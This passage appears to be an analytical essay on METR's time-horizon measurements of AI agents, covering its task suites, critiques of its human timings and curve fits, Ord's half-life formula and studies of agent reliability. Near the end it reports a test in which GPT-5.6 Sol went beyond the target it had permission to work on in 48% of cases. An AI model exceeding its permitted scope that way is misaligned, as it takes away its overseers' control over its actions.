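The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering the time horizons of early models and raising those of later ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR also switched to different testing software, but this had little effect. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting tasks.

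The starting year matters even more than the choice of suite. On TH1.1, the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year at the rate since 2024, compared with less than fourfold at the rate since 2019. Growth has probably sped up, because o3 was already well above the long-run trend in 2025. But a trend that starts in 2024 is based on few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, so they put little confidence in a trend fitted to those alone.

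### Running out of long tasks

As models improved, TH1.1 became saturated and the confidence intervals widened. METR's January figures for several models show the intervals before that happened. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher in March:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
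|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

To locate a model's horizon precisely, METR needs many tasks shorter and longer than it, including some that the model usually fails. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and none over 30 hours. Suppose those 31 tasks were the only evidence of where a model's curve crosses 50%. Solving three more of them would raise the success rate by about ten percentage points. With *β* = 0.6, a rise from 50% to 60% would lengthen the horizon by 60%.

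The upper limit of the interval is affected most. A model that solves most one-hour tasks cannot have a horizon of ten minutes, so the shorter tasks still rule out a very low figure. But if the model also solves many of the longest tasks, little in the data rules out a very high one. This had already happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1, where its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 lowered the upper limit to 729 minutes, but the interval widened again with Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

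METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at more than 14 hours. On March 3 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction probably explains the lower figure Cotra gave two days later. She wrote that she did not take the specific number literally, because there were so few long tasks and many of the figures for how long they take humans were guesses. METR estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

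In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no further models to TH1.1.

### The November 2026 update

METR released a third suite, TH2, on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence about how far AI could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite contains tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks. METR also tested models on work that requires judgment, and they did less well on it.

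*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person roughly a work week. It credits the news site The Information and gives no confidence interval for either figure. A work week is about 40 hours, which is longer than the longest task in TH1.1. TH2 can measure stronger models, but its human times are mostly estimates, so the new horizons rest on less direct evidence than those of 2025.

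A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the two recent rates on TH1.1 (131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024). The update therefore supports continued fast growth, but it does not show that growth has sped up or slowed down since January. Faisal and Newsroom America wrote that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months. This is close to the TH1.1 rate since 2023, but METR's original figure in March 2025 was seven months.

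### What METR concludes from the trend

METR's main claim is that the length of software tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth largely to better reasoning, tool use and recovery from mistakes. They read a random sample of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 failures, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

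Kwa and colleagues also extended the trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful at about that point. At the long-run rate, their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% confidence interval about two years wide. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, a one-month horizon could arrive in 2027 or even late 2026. The November figures are closer to this faster rate. Going from 40 hours to 160 would take two more doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate.

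The interval around mid-2029 allows for errors in measuring the past trend but not for a change in the trend. Kwa and colleagues thought that growth in computing power might slow and that automated AI research might speed up progress. The interval also leaves out the possibility that AI improves more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. They considered these omissions a larger source of uncertainty than the errors it does include. Their forecast that AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years was therefore conditional on the results carrying over to real software work.

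METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program cannot score. A model that can match eight hours of a newcomer's work may still be far from matching eight hours of an experienced employee's.

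## Objections to the human times and the fitted trend

METR measures AI models by how long tasks take people, so errors in the human times carry over to the models' time horizons. If people took too long on every task, every horizon is too long, and if they took too long only on the hardest tasks, the growth rate is wrong as well. Critics have made both complaints, and some also object to the small number of tasks or to the curves METR fits. The human times probably overstate how long an experienced employee would need, perhaps several times over. This does little to undermine the growth trend since 2019, but the faster growth of recent years is less certain because it depends on long tasks, most of which METR has not timed anyone doing.

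### The people METR timed

Witkin, who would discard the chart, focuses on HCAST, the task set that supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mainly through METR employees' professional contacts. The recruits made 563 attempts. METR's original suite used 97 of the tasks and 286 successful attempts, an average of about three per task. Witkin argues that three people from one social network can't represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans," the word METR used in its summary.

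The small number of people matters less than it sounds. Suppose the time for each task is typically wrong by a factor of two, in a random direction, and that 30 tasks determine where a model's curve crosses 50%. The errors partly cancel, leaving an average error of about 1/√30 of a doubling, or 13%. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, made a similar point in a note for METR in January 2026. When METR added random noise to the human times, the results barely changed. But averaging doesn't help if METR's contacts are all faster or all slower than other engineers, because a shared error doesn't cancel.

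Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. The rate was $50 to $100 an hour, with two bonuses based on the average time people took on the task. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate for that average time, and the fastest person also received the full rate for it. At $80 an hour, on a task that took two hours on average, success would earn an extra $80 and the fastest time another $160. A person with little hope of being fastest could earn $80 more by taking an extra hour.

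That reasoning assumes the person has nothing else to do. Someone who finished early could start another METR task at the same hourly rate and try for another bonus, so working slowly would not earn them more as long as METR had more tasks to offer. Hourly pay may still have lengthened the times somewhat, but Witkin does not estimate by how much.

He also cites METR's review of 50 recorded attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up a network connection.

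### Newcomers and maintainers

Witkin's best evidence is a small METR experiment that used real issues from one of METR's own software projects. The METR engineers who maintained the project resolved the issues 5 to 18 times faster than the outside professionals METR had hired. If the same correction applied to the whole chart, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall from 320 minutes to between 18 and 64.

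*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, an earlier blog post, draws on the same experiment. The models' results on these issues matched METR's main findings only when METR used the outsiders' times. The blogger concludes that METR is comparing AI with the wrong people, since most programmers work on code they know. METR had tried to limit the problem by choosing tasks that need little background knowledge. The blogger objects that such tasks are unlike most programming jobs, where people can use what they know about a project.

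METR accepts that its human times are those of a new hire or freelancer. In his note, Kwa added that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed. He thought METR's choices were reasonable and that applying them consistently mattered most.

Dividing every horizon by 5 or 18 would be a mistake, because the experiment used issues from a project the maintainers knew well, where familiarity helps most. Most HCAST tasks are self-contained, so even an excellent engineer would be seeing the code for the first time. The right comparison also depends on the question. A company deciding whether to hire a freelancer or use a model for an isolated job can use METR's times, while one considering replacing an experienced employee should expect much shorter horizons.

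Some of METR's choices make the human times too short. METR ignores failed attempts, although a person who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. Kwa wrote that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but that counting failures this way would raise the measured lengths. METR also averages successful times with the geometric mean, and an ordinary average would give times about 25% longer.

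### When errors change the growth rate

Defenders of the chart often say that errors in the human times affect the level of the trend and not its slope. This is true only if the errors are about the same size at every task length. Suppose the best measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months:

| Error in the human times | True starting horizon | True final horizon | Doublings | Doubling time |
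|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 16 hours | 4 | 4 months |
| Every time is five times too long | 12 minutes | 3.2 hours | 4 | 4 months |
| Only the long tasks are wrong, by a factor of four | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 | 8 months |

In the second case, AI is less capable than it appears on the chart but improves just as fast. In the third, the real improvement is a quarter of the measured improvement, and the doubling time is twice as long.

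Witkin thinks the third case is realistic because having the right specialty can't save much time on a one-minute task but might greatly shorten an eight-hour one. METR's sample contained many experienced engineers working outside their specialties, so replacing them with specialists would reduce the human times most on long tasks and lengthen the doubling time.

Kwa replies that the tasks span such a wide range of lengths, from seconds to many hours, that even an error of this kind would not change the long-run doubling time much. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon doubled 11.7 times, or once every 6.3 months. If o3's horizon were five times too long and GPT-2's were correct, 9.4 doublings would remain, one every 7.9 months. Even if o3's were 18 times too long, the doubling time would be 9.8 months. Growth would still be exponential, though clearly slower than METR reported.

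Errors in the human times affect the recent growth rate more than the long-run rate because the recent period covers fewer doublings. On TH1.1, METR's January 2026 suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. If the human times were four times too high for the long tasks but accurate for the short ones, there would have been only 4.5 doublings, or one every 7.1 months. That is almost exactly the rate METR originally reported for the years since 2019, so the apparent acceleration would disappear.

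METR can't easily rule this out, because it has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. METR also revised the human times of 26 tasks when it released TH1.1. Kwa reported a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a consistent error in the length of long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. The same concern applies to TH2, the November 2026 suite, whose much longer tasks mostly have estimated times.

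Other errors would make the chart understate growth. Witkin counts the time people spend reading instructions as evidence of inflated times, but it inflates short tasks proportionally more than long ones. If instructions take up half of a 10-minute task and a negligible share of an eight-hour task, a model whose horizon grows from 10 minutes to 8 hours has improved by a factor of about 96 in actual work, not 48. Ignoring failures probably has a similar effect, because people fail more often on hard tasks, so the measured times of long tasks are more likely to come from unusually quick people.

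Nobody knows the combined effect of these errors. Witkin shows that the human times could distort the growth rate, but he doesn't show that the distortion is large or even that it makes growth look too fast. To settle this, METR would need to time specialists on a sample of its long tasks and compare their times with its estimates.

### Including the uncertainty in the human times

METR's confidence intervals treat each human time as exact, so they ignore the uncertainty in what Witkin considers the weakest part of the data. He expected proper intervals for the human times to be enormous, if anyone could calculate them at all. The people timed were not a random sample, and many of the times came from the same person doing several tasks.

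In November 2026 ErnestScribbler, a user of the forum LessWrong, tried to account for this uncertainty in the human times, using code written almost entirely by AI. The analysis allowed for tasks with only a few human attempts, for failed attempts and for times that were only estimates. It then calculated how the resulting uncertainty affected the models' horizons and the doubling time.

The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but including failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.3 hours.

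However, random errors in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals only slightly. Witkin was probably right that the times of individual tasks are very uncertain, but wrong to think this would make the overall result unreliable. Reanalyzing the times can't settle his complaint about recruitment, because it wouldn't reveal any bias shared by everyone in METR's network.

ErnestScribbler also suggested that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them, and METR would underestimate how fast horizons are growing. This can't be checked with METR's public data, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed.

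### Fourteen tasks and some public solutions

With too few tasks, horizon estimates would be unreliable even if the human times were perfect. In *How to game the METR plot*, posted in December 2025, the LessWrong user shash42 observed that the best models' horizons had been between one and four hours that year. Only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range, so solving one more raises a model's success rate there by seven percentage points. If those tasks alone determined where the curve crossed 50%, that gain could lengthen the horizon by about 40%.

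METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but none of those that take two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests. Shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons. If so, company policy on one subject partly determined the model's horizon.

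The post's title refers to the descriptions of HCAST tasks that METR's collaborators had published. A developer could raise its models' horizon by buying or generating similar practice problems in cybersecurity and machine learning. Shash42 didn't accuse any company of doing this deliberately. But AI companies have commercial reasons to train on such tasks anyway, so Shash42 warned against assuming that progress on the chart would extend to other work.

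Witkin also notes that 64 HCAST tasks, or 34%, have public solutions, though METR's chart uses only part of HCAST. He identified 35 of the 46 task families on the chart. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public but the solutions weren't. METR says about 15% of its whole suite is public.

By a rough calculation, memorized solutions could make a model's measured horizon about twice as long as it should be. The original tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, a range of about 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of a model's horizon would add about six percentage points to its overall score. Suppose that 34% of the 97 HCAST tasks on the chart, or about 33 of the 170 tasks, have public solutions. A model that would otherwise solve 70% of all tasks would gain about six points, or one doubling, if it had memorized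 every one of those solutions. That would be a serious error for a single model, but measured horizons have doubled nearly twelve times since 2019.

A more basic complaint in the post rests on the same arithmetic. Shash42 reproduced METR's exponential trend using only the models' overall scores, not which tasks they had solved, and suggested that the curve METR uses produces exponential growth almost automatically. A reader illustrated this with scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was nine percentage points ahead of o3, which at six points per doubling makes its horizon 2.8 times as long, close to the 3.1 times that METR found on its original suite.

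The choice of curve turned out to make little difference to the trend. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth, though with very wide error bars. Another reader estimated success rates only from tasks close to each length, so that results on easy tasks couldn't influence the estimate for hard ones. This also gave a similar trend with wider error bars. Shash42 then accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

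According to the METR employee, the trend arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time and the models' scores on them have risen steadily. Neither fact guarantees exponential growth, because if the scores had stopped rising, the horizon would have too. A chart of raw scores would look less dramatic but be no more objective, because its shape would depend on how many easy and hard tasks the testers had included. Human time has the advantage that testers can measure it separately from the models' performance.

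The very short SWAA tasks contribute a lot to the long-run trend, and Kwa acknowledges that the error bars would be extremely wide without them. However, an early version of METR's main paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), checked the trend without these tasks and found that the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019.

These arguments are a good reason to ignore small differences between models. Kwa wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest, but not precise enough to detect a 10% or 20% difference.

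### Unequal steps in difficulty

METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can be steep in one place and flat in another. They used the same curve for all the AI models.

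They tried two versions. The simpler one changes only the line. The other is an item-response model, which also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and allows for similarities within task families and agreement between repeated runs. An AI model either always succeeded or always failed on 83% of the tasks it tried, while METR's approach would predict about 60%. Six runs on one task therefore provide less information than six independent results.

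To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both new versions did better on average than the best of METR's methods on all 12, though the advantage for most individual AI models was too small to be certain.

The new curve is close to METR's straight line except for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Part of the explanation may be that people spend much of a 5- to 15-minute task reading instructions, as METR observed, and extra reading takes a person longer without making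 the task much harder for AI.

The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, all the methods give nearly the same horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time. After they adjusted the scale, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of AI ability than of the length of tasks AI can complete.

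Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR measured the human times well and chose representative tasks, so they don't answer Witkin. They also don't challenge the exponential growth. They warn that in future suites, difficulty may level off or climb steeply again among tasks longer than those in TH1.1, and that the usual checks on a straight-line fit would not detect it. A jump from one week to one month could then be much easier, or much harder, than the jump from one day to one week.

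METR has also studied the effect of its statistical choices. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the curve-fitting mistake METR corrected in March 2026 was an unnecessary penalty term. The shared slope that Nguyen and Fithian started from came from this work by METR's Alexander Barry.

### Exponential or S-shaped growth

A final group of critics accepts METR's horizons but disputes how they will grow. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit such a curve at least as well as an exponential one, and that the fastest growth might already be over.

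The two kinds of growth are almost impossible to tell apart early on. The standard S-curve, called a logistic curve, has the formula

*h* = *L* × e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*)

where *L* is the ceiling and *x* increases steadily with time. Long before the curve approaches its ceiling, e^*x* is tiny, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, and *h* is almost equal to *L* × e^*x*, which is an exponential. The gap between the two depends on how close the S-curve is to its ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, it is only 5% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling, it is 50% below. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the horizons would compare as follows:

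| Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 hour |
| 4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 16 hours | 13.8 hours |
| 64 hours | 39.0 hours |
| 256 hours | 71.9 hours |
| 1,024 hours | 91.1 hours |

METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two, so even the difference between 64 and 39 hours would be hard to detect from one model. Jonas Moss showed the same problem with METR's real data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026). Four reasonable growth curves fit the TH1.1 results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

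Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had also fitted a logistic curve and placed the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on June 6, 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models released around that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's original suite, which implies a ceiling of only three to four hours.

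This S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 compared with 340), but the comparison was not fair, as Ge and colleagues noted. They fitted their curve to horizons in minutes and measured the error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm, so errors on the last few models count far more in their comparison. An error of 10% on a horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting zero for a five-minute horizon adds only 25. The S-curve also has one more parameter than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had used to fit it.

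They offered a second model with a more plausible account of the growth. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, each following its own S-curve. OpenAI introduced reasoning with o1-preview in September 2024. They estimated that progress in basic models began to slow in November 2024 and that progress in reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. They also proved that a product of S-curves can keep growing as long as new curves are added, then levels off after the last one. On this view, extending METR's exponential means predicting that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will continue, which statistics alone can't confirm.

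Some evidence supports the idea that reasoning drove recent growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear speed-up in several measures of capability around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI cautioned that the speed-up might be smaller on work that is harder to check than mathematics and programming.

Horizons measured since then have not leveled off. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the analysis, had a horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite, though its confidence interval still included a ceiling of three to four hours. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a lower limit of 5.3 hours, which is above that ceiling. This result contradicted the simple S-curve within about a month of the curve's publication.

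The second model's forecast held up longer. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattened. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about ten hours for early July. By then reasoning would have been about halfway to its ceiling and basic models nearly at theirs, so the forecast leaves room for roughly one more doubling, to about 20 hours. According to Faisal, the leading models had reached a horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours, by November.

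The November figure depends on TH2's estimated human times. Those times would have to be inflated twofold relative to the old ones to bring 40 hours down to 20. That is possible, but the horizon would still be at the top of the forecast rather than leveling off below it. Four months is also a short time to detect a plateau. Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction, and asked people to check both forecasts against new data. So far the new data favor METR's forecast, and the horizon has grown faster than METR's original seven-month trend. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling would still fit everything METR has measured.

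## Success rates, subject areas and unsupervised work

METR's headline time horizon is the length of tasks that a model fails half the time. Gary Marcus and other skeptics think a 50% success rate is far too low a standard for calling a task automated, and requiring a rate near 100% does shorten the horizon drastically. A model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success may reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about half an hour. Horizons are also much shorter in some subjects than in software. But horizons at 80% success and in other subjects have grown exponentially too, though not always at the same speed, so neither point shows that progress is slow.

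### A half-life for AI agents

A long task usually has many steps, and an error in any of them can ruin the result. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI agent has a roughly constant chance of making a fatal error in each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive sample decays:

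success rate = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a week's work (40 hours). It has only a 25% chance of completing a two-week, 80-hour task, because it has to succeed in both weeks.

Ord's formula gives the longest task an agent can complete with success rate *p* as *T* × log₂(1/*p*), where *T* is the agent's 50% horizon. For 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is about 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The table uses a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly the figure Faisal gives for GPT-6 Astra. The last two columns show how long the horizon at each success rate would take to reach 40 hours.

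| Success rate | Horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | None | None |
| 80% | 13 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 6 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 95% | 3 hours | 26 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 66 months | 34 months |

Beyond a 99% success rate, each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the task horizon by ten. The horizon must double 3.3 times to return to its previous length, which takes about two years at METR's original rate and one year at the latest rate.

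### How well the formula fits

Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents. It fit some agents better than METR's curve did and others worse, and he judged the two curves about equally good overall. His curve has only one adjustable number, while METR's has two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison, and he called the evidence suggestive.

The formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be 32% of its 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 80% horizon was 25% of the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, lists GPT-5's estimates as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, or 18%. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were about one hour and 14.5 hours, or 7%. Newer models therefore fail more often on fairly short tasks than the formula predicts from their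 success on long ones.

One likely reason is that some kinds of task are much more error-prone than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of its tasks and 160 hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is about 30 hours, but its 80% horizon is only 6.7 hours, or 22% of that. Ord recognized that a mixture like this would make the overall success curve depart from his formula even if the formula held for each kind of task. GPT-5's results on tasks near its own horizon look like an extreme mixture, since it always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third.

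METR's method probably makes the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons look wider than it is. METR describes each model's whole success curve with only two numbers, so extra successes on the longest tasks make the curve flatter. This can lower a model's 80% horizon even if it has become no worse at short tasks. METR found that other reasonable curves would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. But even if Opus 4.6's 80% horizon were two hours, it would be well below the four hours that Ord's formula gives when applied to the later estimate of 12 hours for the model's 50% horizon.

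The 35 minutes in the table may therefore be too high. A curve of METR's type with a typical slope gives 12 minutes for the same 40-hour model. The two curves fit the available data about equally well, but they differ by a factor of three at a 99% success rate.

Human success fell more slowly than Ord's formula predicts. The people METR timed succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. The formula would then imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. This may be because people are better than AI agents at noticing and fixing their mistakes. Ord warned that the pattern could also come from pooling people of different skill levels, because the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

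### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 4% chance of passing 30 tasks in a row, so a perfect result on 30 tasks can't distinguish a 90% success rate from 99%, though a perfect result on 300 could. The tasks would need to be varied so that they include the unusual cases that make agents fail in real use.

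Faulty tasks are an even bigger problem. If 2% of the tasks had broken graders, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would put its 99% horizon at zero. The suites METR has used would also need many more very short tasks. By Ord's formula, an agent with a two-hour horizon reaches 99% only on tasks under two minutes, and METR notes that it is hard to design such tasks and to time people on them reliably.

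### When a 50% success rate is enough

A model that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and checking the model's attempt takes one. The person spends one hour if the attempt is good and nine if they have to do the task themselves. The average is five hours, a saving of three. Trying the model first saves time on average as long as checking takes less than the success rate multiplied by the length of the task, which here is four hours.

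A low success rate matters least for proofs that a computer can verify and programs with thorough tests. The model behind OpenAI's October release of mathematical results made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried, but a correct proof of an open problem is worth many failed attempts.

Repeated attempts at a task help less than they would if the attempts were independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that a model's runs on the same task are not independent, so a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it succeeds half the time on those mixed tasks, five attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 66%.

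Even a high success rate may save little work if errors are hard to spot. An agent that issues 1,000 refunds a day with 98% accuracy makes 20 mistakes, and someone may have to check all 1,000 to find them. Kwa wrote that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failure is costly and the results are hard to verify. He also warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. Even if a person has to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

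### Whether agents have become more reliable

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a user can predict when an agent will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

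They ran every task five times and also tried it with reworded instructions, simulated software faults and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. From the results they calculated 12 measures in four groups:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time it tries a task.
- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy it keeps when the wording, software or data format changes.
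- **Predictability** is whether its confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues left out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with software faults, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Their confidence matched their average success rate more closely over time, but on GAIA they became no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is right on average, but the user still doesn't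 know which results to check. Agents also broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Agents may fail less often than before despite the slow rise in reliability. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency of outcome on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the maximum. If it starts succeeding 60% of the time, its consistency drops to 0.04, although it has become far more useful. Consistency and success rate converge only at high success rates, and an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a consistency of 0.96. The overall reliability score also penalizes an agent that reaches the right answer by a different route each time, which many users wouldn't mind.

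The study is therefore better evidence about unattended use than about the speed of progress. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programming assistants became popular despite their errors because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and none of the models released since September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one of the company's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement in one kind of safety, but it doesn't show whether Astra gives consistent results on ordinary work.

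### Shorter horizons in other subjects

METR's main chart covers software and closely related work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for other subjects from nine existing benchmarks. METR took most of the scores from published results rather than running the tests itself, measured or estimated how long the tasks take people, and worked out which horizon would produce each score. Where a benchmark published only an overall percentage, METR had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as in its own task suite.

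| Subject | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

Computer use here means operating websites and programs designed for people, partly by looking at the screen and clicking. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than 100 minutes is between 1 and 2.5 minutes. Poor tools may explain some of the gap, since the OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Physical tasks can be just as hard for AI. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

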